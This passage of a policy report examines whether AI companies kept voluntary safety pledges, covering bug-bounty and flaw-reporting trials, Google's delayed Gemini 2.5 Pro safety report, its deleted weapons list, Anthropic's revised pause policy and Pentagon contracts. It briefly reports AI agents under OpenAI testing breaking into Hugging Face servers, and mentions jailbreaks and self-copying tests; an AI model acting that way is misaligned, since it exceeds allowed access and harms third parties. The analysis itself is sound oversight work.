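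*AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, a July 2024 check by journalists at Transformer, quotes Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, who thought most companies were technically meeting most commitments, but often weakly. Google, Microsoft and Meta paid bounties for reports of security flaws, but their programmes excluded jailbreaks, tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, although they had specifically agreed to. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous hacking, which could be a precursor to self-copying.

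Stein-Perlman also said that OpenAI broke the commitment by excluding problems with its models from its bounty programme. Wang and colleagues still gave OpenAI both available points for bounties. OpenAI may have widened the programme between July and December, or Wang and colleagues may have interpreted the commitment less strictly than Stein-Perlman did.

### Sending the companies test reports

In February 2024 a researcher tested whether companies were keeping their promise to the White House to encourage reports of weaknesses in their models. Several had made related promises to the British government before its AI summit. The researcher looked up how each company received such reports, sent trial reports to see whether anyone dealt with them, and scored the results out of 20.

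| Company | Indicators met in the study by Wang and colleagues | Trial reports (out of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 12 |
| Anthropic | 80% | 13 |
| Google | 77% | 20 (Google DeepMind, tested separately: 18) |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18 |
| Amazon | 67% | 6 |
| Meta | 67% | 14 |
| IBM | 53% | 5 |
| Nvidia | 50% | 20 |
| Salesforce | 50% | 9 |
| Cohere | 43% | 12 |
| Adobe | 37% | 6 |
| Inflection | 37% | 16 |
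| Palantir | 37% | 5 |
| Scale AI | 37% | 4 |
| Stability AI | 37% | 1 |
| Apple | 13% | Had not yet signed |

A company could have scored 17 just by listing an email address and answering messages, and only Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Nvidia scored higher. The same researcher found a press office email address for every company within minutes, so the companies are evidently able to receive messages when they want to.

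The two sets of scores are related, but not closely, with a correlation of about 0.5 across the fifteen companies in both, where 1 would be perfect. Nvidia had an excellent process for handling reports and a middling score for public evidence, while Amazon was the reverse. The scores were dated ten months apart and the trial covered only a small part of what the companies had promised, so neither result refutes the other. Still, a company's documents seem to be a rough guide at best to what happens when someone tries to use the service they describe.

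The trial also set a low standard. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) criticises companies that offer only an email address. It recommends a reporting system that lets outsiders report a flaw anonymously and stay in touch with the company while it works on a fix. Progress since then has been slow. In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that researchers who discover jailbreaks still have no safe and reliable way to tell the companies. Fixing this would cost a frontier developer very little, so it is hard to blame competition for the delay.

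### What the companies promised in Seoul

At the British summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, four leading developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute the agreed access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the next summit, in Seoul. The sixteen original signatories were more international than the White House group, and included Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu from China. Musk's xAI also signed. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more organisations had joined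 by February 2025.

The companies repeated the eight White House commitments in shortened form, as best practices that they would follow. They also promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text, in which the companies agreed to:

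- assess the risks of their models, including before deploying them;
- set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and explain how they chose them;
- describe how they would keep risks below those thresholds, and what they would do if a model reached one;
- assign people and resources to all this;
- be open about how they were putting it into practice, unless this would increase risk or reveal disproportionately sensitive commercial information;
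- explain how outsiders such as governments and academics were involved, if at all.

The companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not reduce a risk enough. This is the kind of if-then commitment that the Carnegie Endowment described, and it could be very expensive to keep. However, each company sets its own thresholds and judges for itself whether a model has reached them. It may also change its approach if it explains the change publicly. Anthropic later rewrote its framework, as the next section describes.

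### Who published a framework

Outsiders could easily check whether companies had met the deadline. When METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, first compared such policies in *Common Elements* after the Seoul summit, three developers, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, had published one with the main elements. All three had done so before they signed in Seoul, so the promise to publish required little more of them.

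Other companies probably did respond to the deadline. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published frameworks in the first half of February 2025, as the Paris summit approached. The timing is better evidence of a pledge's influence than anything in the White House study, because companies that had gone years without a framework produced one within days of the agreed date. xAI had only a draft in February. It promised a revised version within three months but took about six.

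By December 2025 twelve developers had published frameworks, according to *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). If that count is complete, at least four of the sixteen original signatories had still not published one ten months after the deadline, and possibly more, since some of the twelve may have joined later. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute found no public framework for three of the companies it assessed (*Indicator Risk Identification*, 2025), though any of the three that did not sign in Seoul had not promised one.

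Publishing a document on time is also the easiest part of the promise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave the twelve frameworks a median score of about 18%. A company that adopted all the best practices found among its peers would score 54%. The paper's main criticism is that the commitments are too vague for outsiders to predict what the companies will do or tell whether they have kept their word. The Seoul deadline may have got more companies to write frameworks, but it did little to make the frameworks precise. Some governments have since made publishing a framework a legal requirement, which this report covers later.

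### Google and Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and claimed that the model beat its rivals on common tests by "meaningful margins". It did not publish a model card, which describes how a developer built and tested a model. Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported the omission on 9 April in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*. A Google spokesperson had told them a week earlier that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". The spokesperson did not answer their questions about whether British or American government evaluators had also tested the model.

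Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, gave TechCrunch a different explanation on 3 April. She said there was no model card because the release was "experimental", a limited way of collecting feedback before the full launch. But the release does not seem to have been limited, since Google had already made the model available to all of its free users, who number in the hundreds of millions, as TIME pointed out.

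Google published a short model card on 16 April, 22 days after the release, with a brief section on safety tests and no mention of outside testers. On 28 April the company added a 17-page document with detailed results. Google's evaluators had found "significant" improvements in areas such as hacking, though none they considered dangerous yet. The document mentioned outside testers but did not name them. PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* notes that the technical reports published over the following weeks did not name them either.

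On 29 August, 60 British parliamentarians published an open letter to Hassabis, whose company is based in London. The campaign group PauseAI UK organised the letter, and its volunteers emailed their representatives asking them to sign. The signatories included Des Browne, a former defence secretary, and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) accused Google of "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public".

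Google replied that it was keeping its public commitments, including those from Seoul. A spokesperson told TIME that Google's models "undergo rigorous safety checks, including by UK AISI and other third-party testers", and that Gemini 2.5 was no exception. (AISI is Britain's AI Safety Institute, which had by then been renamed the AI Security Institute.) The company eventually named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis as three of the other testers. But it said it had given the institute the model only after releasing it to the public.

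### Did Google break its word?

The answer depends on which promise one looks at.

| What Google promised | What it did | Case for a breach |
|---|---|---|
| To publish a safety framework by the Paris summit (Seoul) | Already had one | None |
| To publish reports on major new models (White House) | Published a short report after 22 days and a fuller one after 34 | Weak, because there was no deadline |
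| To assess risks before deployment and consider outside evaluations "as appropriate" (Seoul) | Says it ran tests before release; gave the British institute access afterwards | Arguable |
| To explain how outsiders are involved, "if at all" (Seoul) | Mentioned unnamed testers after 34 days and named them after five months | Strong |

Google has a decent defence of the report's timing. It had promised to publish reports, but not on the day of release, and taking a few extra weeks might produce a better one. But many people would assume that a safety report comes out with the product, because users want to know about the risks before they start using it. Google knew how people would interpret its promise and could have corrected them when it signed. The report's content is also a problem for Google, because the White House commitment specified what a report should contain, including the safety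 evaluations and the results of attempts to attack the model, and the short card of 16 April covered little of this.

Google can defend its record on testing before deployment by citing the phrase "as appropriate", which lets the company decide when outside evaluations matter. Its position is stronger if Apollo Research or another of the testers had the model before 25 March. The Seoul signatories also defined "frontier AI" but not "deploying", so Google could in principle argue that an experimental release did not count. The parliamentarians answered that a model is deployed when anyone on the internet can use it. That is surely the ordinary meaning of the word, and a promise would protect nobody if a company could suspend it by calling its product experimental.

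Google looks worst on the promise to explain the role of outsiders. The words "if at all" mean that a company can comply without involving any outsiders, provided it says so. Google could have met the commitment with one honest sentence in April. Instead, it didn't answer direct questions, and it took five months and a letter from 60 parliamentarians to get the names. PauseAI calls this an explicit breach, and on balance that seems fair, although the text can also be read as requiring an account of Google's general process and not of every model. PauseAI accuses Google of violating only the spirit of the promise to assess risks beforehand.

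xAI did worse than Google. When the letter came out, it had not published a safety report for Grok 4, which it had released in July. OpenAI took 22 days to publish a report on its Deep Research tool, as long as Google took with its first model card. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reported that OpenAI declined to publish one for GPT-4.1 on the grounds that it was "not a frontier model". That argument exploits the same kind of gap in scope as the one in the July version of the White House commitments. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, told TIME that his group chose Google because it was nearby. That was somewhat unfair to Google, but it has no bearing on whether Google kept its promise.

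The critics could make their case only because Google had promised something fairly definite. They could cite a numbered paragraph, compare it with a dated series of publications and ask a question with a factual answer. Google had also signed Conway's letter, but that letter's commitment to a better future for humanity was too vague for parliamentarians to challenge Hassabis on in the same way.

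Google faced no consequences apart from bad publicity. Peter Kyle, who later became Britain's technology secretary, had said during the 2024 election campaign that he would "require" leading AI companies to share their safety tests. By February 2025 the government had reportedly delayed its plans for AI regulation to stay closer to the Trump administration's approach. Miller concluded that "voluntary commitments are just not working" and called for regulation. Kevin Bankston, an adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, had told Nolan and Kahn in April that lawmakers would need to impose transparency rules if companies kept stumbling. Defenders of the White House commitments called them a good first step in 2024, because companies could try out a policy faster than legislators could pass it. The dispute over Gemini partly supports their argument, because it showed which words a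 future rule would have to define.

The parliamentarians asked Google for most of those definitions. They wanted it to treat any publicly accessible model as deployed, publish a timeline for its safety reports, and name each model's testers and the dates of their work. If Google had promised in Seoul to publish detailed safety results within 30 days of giving the public access to a model, its deadline for Gemini 2.5 Pro would have been 24 April, even if it called the release "experimental". The short model card came out on 16 April, before that deadline, but the detailed results came out four days after it.

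## Two withdrawn promises: Google on weapons and Anthropic on pausing

Google and its critics disagreed about whether it had kept its Seoul commitments, but in two other cases a company withdrew a promise. In February 2025 Google deleted its 2018 list of AI applications it would not pursue, which included weapons. A year later Anthropic withdrew its commitment to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. Both companies cited competition.

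### The letter against Project Maven

Google was a contractor on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse footage from surveillance drones. In April 2018 about 3,000 Google employees signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the project and to adopt and enforce a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would "ever build warfare technology". Global News' *Google employees ask tech giant to pull out of Pentagon AI project* reprinted the letter in full.

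Diane Greene, a Google director, had assured staff that the technology would not fly drones or launch weapons. The signatories replied that the military could easily use it to help with those tasks once Google had delivered it. They also said that Google could not justify the work by pointing to Microsoft and Amazon, which were taking part too, because Google had a motto, "don't be evil", and could lose the trust of billions of users. They warned that the contract would make it harder for Google to compete for talent.

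*Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) reports that dozens of employees resigned the following month. Google decided not to renew the contract, and on 7 June Pichai published the company's AI Principles.

### What Google said it would not build

Google described the principles as "concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development". Seven of them were objectives, such as being socially beneficial and avoiding unfair bias. Below them came a list headed "AI applications we will not pursue", with four entries:

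- AI that would probably do harm overall;
- weapons, and anything else that has injuring people, or directly helping to injure them, as its "principal purpose or implementation";
- surveillance that breaks "internationally accepted norms";
- AI meant for purposes that conflict with human rights or international law as most countries understand them.

This list allowed more military work than the employees had wanted. A system that finds vehicles in drone footage is surely warfare technology, but Google could argue that its principal purpose is to recognise objects. Whether it "directly" facilitates injury depends on how many people and decisions come between the image and the missile launch. Google also said it would keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. Kelleher's headline called the pledge vague on the day it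 came out.

Still, it was much more specific than anything in Conway's letter, and an employee who thought a project crossed one of these lines could cite a company document. Human Rights Watch acknowledges this benefit in *Google Announces Willingness to Develop AI for Weapons* (2025) but questions how closely Google followed the principles.

Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, had made stricter promises. When its founders sold it to Google in 2014, the agreement barred any military or intelligence use of its technology, according to Hassabis. In 2018 the laboratory also pledged to "neither participate in nor support" the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. Hassabis and Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, signed that pledge personally. Alex Turner, a former research scientist at Google DeepMind, recounts both promises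 in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*.

Google returned to defence work while its list was still in force. It joined Amazon in Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to supply cloud computing and AI to Israel, and won a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract. Neither contract was for weapons, and Google said Nimbus was not meant for sensitive military or intelligence work. Customers decide how to use the computing power a cloud provider sells them, so a promise about the provider's own purposes is easy to keep and gives little information about what those customers do.

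### The list disappears

On 4 February 2025 Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice president, announced that Google was updating its principles. They explained the change in *Responsible AI*, a post that also introduced the company's annual report on the subject. They wrote that AI had grown from a niche research topic into a general-purpose technology used by billions of people, and that governments and standards bodies had since published frameworks of their own. They also described "a global competition taking place for AI leadership" and argued that democracies should lead and work with companies to support national security.

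Hassabis and Manyika did not mention that the list had gone. The table compares its entries with what they wrote in the post.

| Subject | 2018 list | February 2025 post |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Google will not design or deploy AI for them | No rule |
| Surveillance | None that violates internationally accepted norms | No rule |
| International law and human rights | No technology whose purpose contravenes them | Google's work will "stay consistent with" them |
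| Other harm | Proceed only if the benefits substantially outweigh the risks | Assess whether the benefits substantially outweigh the risks |

The important loss is in the first two rows. In 2018, a manager who wanted to build a weapon had to show that the list did not cover it. In 2025, the manager only had to argue that the weapon was lawful and worth the risk. The last two rows changed less than some critics suggest.

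*Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (2025), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, called the new wording an "almost meaningless reference to human rights". Amnesty International asked Google to reverse the change and warned legislators not to be distracted by a "facade of self-regulation". In the BBC's *Concern over Google ending ban on AI weapons*, Anna Bacciarelli of Human Rights Watch said the decision showed why voluntary principles cannot replace binding law. Her organisation expected a race to the bottom.

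Three US senators, Edward Markey, Jeffrey Merkley and Peter Welch, wrote to Pichai on 19 February and complained that Google's post "made no reference to the removal of these long-standing commitments" (Office of Senator Markey, 2025). They asked why Google had removed the limits, whether it was already developing anything that could count as a weapon, and whether it would consult workers and outside experts before doing work the old list had ruled out.

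Google can say that it never promised the principles would be permanent. In 2018 it announced a "willingness to adapt our approach as we learn over time", and it changed the text in public, more than a year before it signed the contract that caused the next revolt. Changing a rule openly is better than secretly ignoring it. But Turner recalls that Hassabis said in an interview after the update that "nothing's changed about our principles", and Google can't take credit for revising a promise openly without admitting that it revised it.

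### Back to the Pentagon

In July 2025 the Pentagon announced awards of up to $200 million each to Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI for AI to use in national security work (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). The Pentagon then pressed the companies to make their models available on classified networks for any lawful purpose, without the restrictions they normally place on users.

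On 27 April 2026 more than 580 Google employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, asked Pichai to refuse. Financial Express' *We call on you, Sundar* quotes their main argument, that harmful uses on a classified network could occur "without our knowledge or the power to stop them", so Google could only guarantee it had no part in them by rejecting all classified work. The employees also appealed to "the values on which this company was built". They could not cite the written rule against weapons that employees had won in 2018, because it was no longer in place.

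The next day, Google confirmed a classified deal allowing the Pentagon to use Gemini for "any lawful government purpose", The Next Web reported. According to the contract, Google's AI is not intended for, and "should not be used for", mass surveillance of Americans or autonomous weapons without proper human supervision. Legal experts told Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, that these phrases do not bind the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock, of the legal research group LawAI, added that Google must remove any technical safeguard that stops the government from doing something lawful. He thought the terms were weaker than OpenAI's, but cautioned that OpenAI had published only a small part of its contract.

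The word "lawful" rules out less than it seems to. American law restricts how the government may spy on citizens, but legal experts told Nolan that officials can buy personal data from commercial brokers and give it to an AI system. Together, such purchases could amount to mass surveillance without breaking any law.

Google might have been able to sign this contract even under its 2018 list, because Gemini is a general-purpose model whose principal purpose is not to injure anyone, and the Pentagon, not Google, would deploy it. The contract is harder to reconcile with the 2018 pledge on autonomous weapons, because supplying AI without an enforceable ban on such weapons may support their development. Turner thinks the contract appears to violate that pledge.

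Google told the Washington Examiner that it was proud to belong to "a broad consortium" of companies that support national security (*Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*, 2026). But The Next Web reported that Google withdrew in February 2026 from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop drone swarms, after an internal ethics review. So Google seems to have kept some limit on building specific weapons after deleting the list, though outsiders no longer know what that limit is.

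### Why the second revolt failed

About a thousand people eventually signed the 2026 letter, a third as many as signed the letter against Maven, and Google kept the contract. Laura Nolan, an engineer who had resigned over Maven, told Fortune that layoffs had weakened employees' position and that after 2018 Google had shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. Some staff did not know about the 2026 letter because Google had not told them about the negotiations.

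Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal with contract language and oversight mechanisms and sent it to Hassabis, who passed it to policy staff. Junior staff reviewed it, but Turner never heard back from senior staff. He urged Dean to threaten to resign, which he believed the 2018 pledge required. Dean had co-signed a brief supporting Anthropic in court against the Pentagon, but he stayed when Google signed the deal. Turner does not know whether Dean privately made the threat, but guesses from the deal's terms that he did not.

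Turner left on 9 June. He argues that people who signed the pledge had three honest options: explain how staying was consistent with it, explain why they no longer held it, or quit. If they do none of these, everyone who negotiates with them learns that they will not act, and "the next commitment they make is worth less". That seems right about reputation, but people who stay can sometimes prevent worse decisions that outsiders never hear about. Turner answers that the contract's terms were close to the worst he had imagined.

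In August, Dean left Google and Hassabis stepped aside as DeepMind's chief executive, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). The news followed months of staff protest, but Dean said he left for the freedom to pursue scientific work that might not be in a company's financial interest. That explanation does not suggest he left over a moral objection to weapons.

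More employees resigned in October. Andreas Kirsch, a researcher, said in IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals* that Google appeared unable to block any Pentagon use of its models. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had joined to work on electricity grids, objected to the Israeli contract as well. She told colleagues in her resignation letter that she no longer believed their technology would have a net positive effect on society, Biddle (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*. A Google spokesperson replied that the company reviews government contracts for compliance with its AI principles and protects employees who raise concerns, according to Financial Express' *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military*. IBTimes UK notes that no reporting has established that Google's models independently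 select targets.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. In September 2023 it published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first frontier safety framework and a template for several others. The policy sorts AI systems into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, based on the levels laboratories use for dangerous microbes. ASL-2 covered the models of the time, and ASL-3 was for models that substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with a search engine or a textbook. Each level came with requirements for security and deployment.

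Anthropic would test its models as it trained them. If a model was about to reach a level whose requirements the company could not yet meet, it would have to pause. The company committed to pause scaling or delay deployment "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply with the safety procedures". The pause would last until the safeguards were ready, which gave the company a commercial reason to develop them.

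The promise applied whatever competitors did, with one narrow exception. Anthropic could envisage loosening the rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that it threatened imminent global catastrophe. The company widened this exception in an October 2024 revision, which said it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones, on the grounds that Anthropic would then be adding little to the total risk.

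The policy did affect Anthropic's actions. In May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help someone make a biological weapon. The work was expensive, but the safeguards were ready in time, so the policy had not yet required Anthropic to pause and fall behind its competitors.

### What version 3.0 put in its place

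Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause for lack of adequate safeguards if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors. The new version differs from the old one only in this case.

| Are the safeguards adequate? | Does Anthropic have a significant lead? | 2023 policy | 2026 policy |
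|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Continue | Continue |
| Yes | No | Continue | Continue |
| No | Yes | Pause | Delay |
| No | No | Pause | May continue |

The bottom row matters most, since several companies release leading models within months of one another. Anthropic also judges for itself whether it has a significant lead. If every developer adopted the same condition, at most one would ever have to stop, and in a close race none would. Transformer covered the change under the headline "The end of voluntary pauses".

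Two kinds of document took over much of the pause's role. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets out Anthropic's plans for improving its security, safeguards and research on controlling AI. Anthropic publishes these goals and grades its own progress towards them, but does not treat them as hard commitments. A Risk Report, due every few months, explains what the company's models can do, what could go wrong, which protections are in place and how much risk remains. Outside reviewers examine it in some circumstances. The policy also separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

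Judged by the tests for a pledge, the new version improves on the old one in some places, because outsiders get more to read, on a schedule, and can notice if a report is late or a goal slips. But it is weaker in the most important place, because a company can publish an alarming Risk Report and go on training.

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic mainly argues that if careful developers pause while careless ones continue, the careless ones will set the pace and the world may be less safe. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that the company would not help anyone by stopping training models. Anthropic added that one company may be unable to achieve some of the strongest protections in the old policy alone, such as security against the most capable governments' hackers. It had also hoped that its example would lead to regulation of the whole industry, but the US government had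 moved in the other direction.

Some invented numbers show what the main argument depends on. Suppose a careful developer has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe and each of two careless ones has a 3% chance, all independent. The chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − 0.99 × 0.97 × 0.97 ≈ 6.9%

If the careful developer stops and nothing else changes, the chance falls to 1 − 0.97 × 0.97, or about 5.9%. So stopping alone reduces the risk unless it makes the other developers dangerous enough to cancel the gain. If each careless developer's risk rose from 3% to 3.5%, for example, the total would return to about 6.9%. Their risk could rise if Anthropic's safety research ended, or if rivals no longer had a cautious competitor to match. It could also fall, since a leading company that stopped publicly and at great expense might frighten governments into acting. Nobody knows which effect is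 larger, and Anthropic has a financial interest in concluding that its absence would make rivals more dangerous.

### An honest revision, or a promise that was never binding?

Anthropic's defenders can argue that once its leaders had concluded they would not pause alone, the honest thing was to say so. If they had left the promise in place, regulators might have relied on a pause that would not happen, and staff would have been under pressure to find that each new model fell just below the threshold. Outsiders can better predict what the company will do from a policy it intends to follow.

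This is a good argument for announcing the change, which Anthropic did better than Google because it published a new policy and explained what had changed. It is less convincing as evidence that the original promise was worth anything. The purpose of promising in 2023 to pause was to bind the company later, when pausing would be expensive and its leaders would see strong reasons not to do it. If they can cancel the promise when they see such reasons, it only covered cases in which they would have wanted to pause anyway. Competition was also foreseeable, since Anthropic already had several powerful rivals when it made the promise.

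Chris Painter, the policy director of METR, told TIME he had a different worry, that without fixed thresholds danger could build up gradually, with no single moment that sets off an alarm. Under the old policy, Anthropic had to answer whether it had reached ASL-3. Each Risk Report can describe slightly more risk than the last, and readers may never object to any one of them.

Anthropic could have reduced the damage by promising in advance to give notice, such as a year, before any weakening of the policy took effect. That promise would have been informative because a company that wants to keep its options open would not like to make it.

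### The dispute with the Pentagon

In the same week, Anthropic was refusing to give up different limits. It had accepted one of the $200 million awards in 2025 and did not object to military work in general, but it insisted that its Claude models not be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted access for all lawful uses and threatened to punish the company if it did not agree, but Amodei refused.

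The government responded at the end of February by ordering the military and all defence contractors to stop using Anthropic's products within six months. It also labelled the company a "supply chain risk", a designation meant for suppliers that an adversary could use for sabotage. The contract was small for a company with annual revenue in the billions, but the label could cost far more, because many large companies that buy AI also sell to the Pentagon. Turner says the label damaged Anthropic's business with such customers.

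OpenAI, which had publicly supported Anthropic's limits, signed its own agreement with the Pentagon. It said the agreement protected the same limits, although some analysts found wide loopholes. Some customers boycotted ChatGPT and at least one senior employee resigned. Nolan reports that Altman later apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it.

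Anthropic sued in March 2026. That month Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, issued a preliminary injunction against the government's measures, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation for the company's public stance. In April a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation, made under another statute, while it considered the case. Both rulings were provisional and did not settle who was right. The company was still contesting the label in May, when Nolan described it as the only AI laboratory to have refused the Pentagon's terms.

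The Pentagon has continued to work with other suppliers. On 31 August it added Grok and ChatGPT to its internal AI portal, which already offered Gemini (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Military staff then had access to models from three of the four companies that had won awards in 2025.

### Was the refusal a costly signal?

Anthropic's refusal comes closer to a costly signal than a signature on a letter. The Pentagon made its threat before Amodei gave his final answer, so he knew refusing might be expensive. Google, OpenAI and xAI faced a similar choice and accepted terms that Anthropic would not.

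One reply from sceptics is that the refusal also benefited Anthropic. Customers who left ChatGPT in protest needed another chatbot, and researchers uneasy about military work had a new reason to prefer Anthropic. An unprincipled executive who foresaw this might have refused too. But refusing would have been a large gamble, because the government's order was immediate and nobody could be sure how many new customers would come or how long they would stay.

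Another reply is that Anthropic refused very little. It was willing to sell AI to the military for most purposes, including intelligence work, and part of its case against autonomous weapons was that today's models are too unreliable for them. That objection could disappear as the models improve. Anyone who thinks, as Liguori does, that AI companies should not help militaries at all will see little difference between Anthropic and Google. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes documents that The Intercept obtained by suing, which concern Anthropic as well as its three competitors.

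Anthropic held to one limit in the same week that it gave up another, which also makes it harder to reach a general verdict on the company's character. Refusing the Pentagon meant losing it and some of its suppliers as customers, but Anthropic went on training models and selling them to everyone else. A long pause could have lost the company its place among the leading developers. The refusal is therefore strong evidence that Anthropic will accept a serious loss to keep a limit on how people use its models, but much weaker evidence that it would stop building them.

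### Does competition wear promises away?

Google and Anthropic gave similar explanations for withdrawing their promises. A company gives up little when it first makes a promise, but it loses more as rivals without the promise take the business. Eventually it drops the promise, and the remaining companies find theirs harder to keep. The Pentagon's negotiations fit this pattern well. With four possible suppliers, the first to agree to "any lawful purpose" gives the Pentagon an alternative to the other three. Once three have agreed, the fourth can still turn down the business, but it can no longer prevent the use it objects to.

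Google's history suggests that competition does not always erode promises. Microsoft and Amazon were already working on Maven in 2018, yet Google gave up its contract. At the time, it was also competing for engineers, many of whom could find another job within weeks and did not want to build weapons. Competition for staff therefore encouraged restraint, even as competition for contracts encouraged military work. By 2026 layoffs had weakened the pressure from staff, and the military market had grown. If this is right, competition strengthens the promises that matter to the staff or customers a company is most afraid of losing.

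A customer who dislikes a seller's terms normally buys elsewhere, but the Pentagon also told its contractors to stop buying from Anthropic. That punishment made refusal riskier for every other company, which is a pressure separate from competition. Nolan notes that Google can now defend its contract by pointing to the legal and business risks of refusing. That defence is stronger than pointing to rivals, although Google had deleted its list a year before anyone threatened Anthropic.

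Competition is also a convenient excuse. It explains why a company might not pause for a year, but Google could have mentioned the deleted list in its announcement and told staff about a contract they would object to without helping a rival.

### Who could hold Anthropic to its word

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which the company described publicly in September 2023, is supposed to resist such pressure. Its few trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, but they hold a special class of shares that lets them choose some of the company's directors. The proportion they choose grows with time and fundraising until it is a majority. The trust is meant to ensure that some directors care about the mission. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, as OpenAI's business now is.

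The trust cannot directly enforce the Responsible Scaling Policy. The 2023 policy required the board to consult the trust before approving any change, but it did not give the trust a veto. The trust's real power is to replace directors. If the trustees disapproved of the new policy on pausing, they could in time appoint directors who would restore the old one. Disinterested trustees protect a promise from greed, but they could still agree with Anthropic that a unilateral pause would be useless.

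Under what Anthropic calls failsafe provisions, a large enough supermajority of shareholders can also change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. One reason for this is that the trust is an experiment and might turn out badly. But shareholders also have the most to gain from weakening it.

If Anthropic lists on the stock market, it will matter who those shareholders are. The Financial Times reported in December 2025 that the company had hired lawyers to prepare for a listing. Suppose, using invented figures, that changing the trust takes 75% of the votes and that founders and staff who believe in the mission hold 30%. They could block any change. If the company then issued new shares and some founders and staff sold theirs, reducing the group's stake to 20%, the other shareholders could change the trust without them. Anthropic could prevent this by giving insiders shares with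 extra votes, as Google's founders did when their company went public, but then the trust's survival would depend on those insiders.

Listed companies have to disclose material risks and important agreements, so a listing could help outsiders see how the trust works and how it could be changed. It would also give the company a daily market price, so the directors would find out what a pause would cost within minutes of announcing it. In 2023 they could promise to pause without anyone knowing that cost.

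## The 2026 calls to slow down and the promise of embedded evaluators

In February 2026, Anthropic gave up its promise to pause alone, arguing that careless rivals would carry on. Five months later, its chief executive and several of its co-founders signed a request for tools that would let every developer slow down together. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI also promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. Outsiders can do little but wait for governments to respond to the request, but they can check the promise about evaluators because the companies and some of the evaluators have described its terms.

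### "Pacing the Frontier"

"Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026, said that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. Its signatories were worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over designing and training their successors, possibly faster than anyone can understand or control. Earlier that month, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers.

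All the signatories worked at AI companies. They numbered 1,134 on the first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and 1,273 verified signatories two days later, according to Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to "deliberately pace" development* (2026). Willison later gave the number as 1,324. Besides Amodei, they included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki; his counterpart at Meta, Shengjia Zhao; and Anca Dragan, who leads work on safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. Sutskever also signed, from his new company, Safe Superintelligence. The next day, Altman said he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

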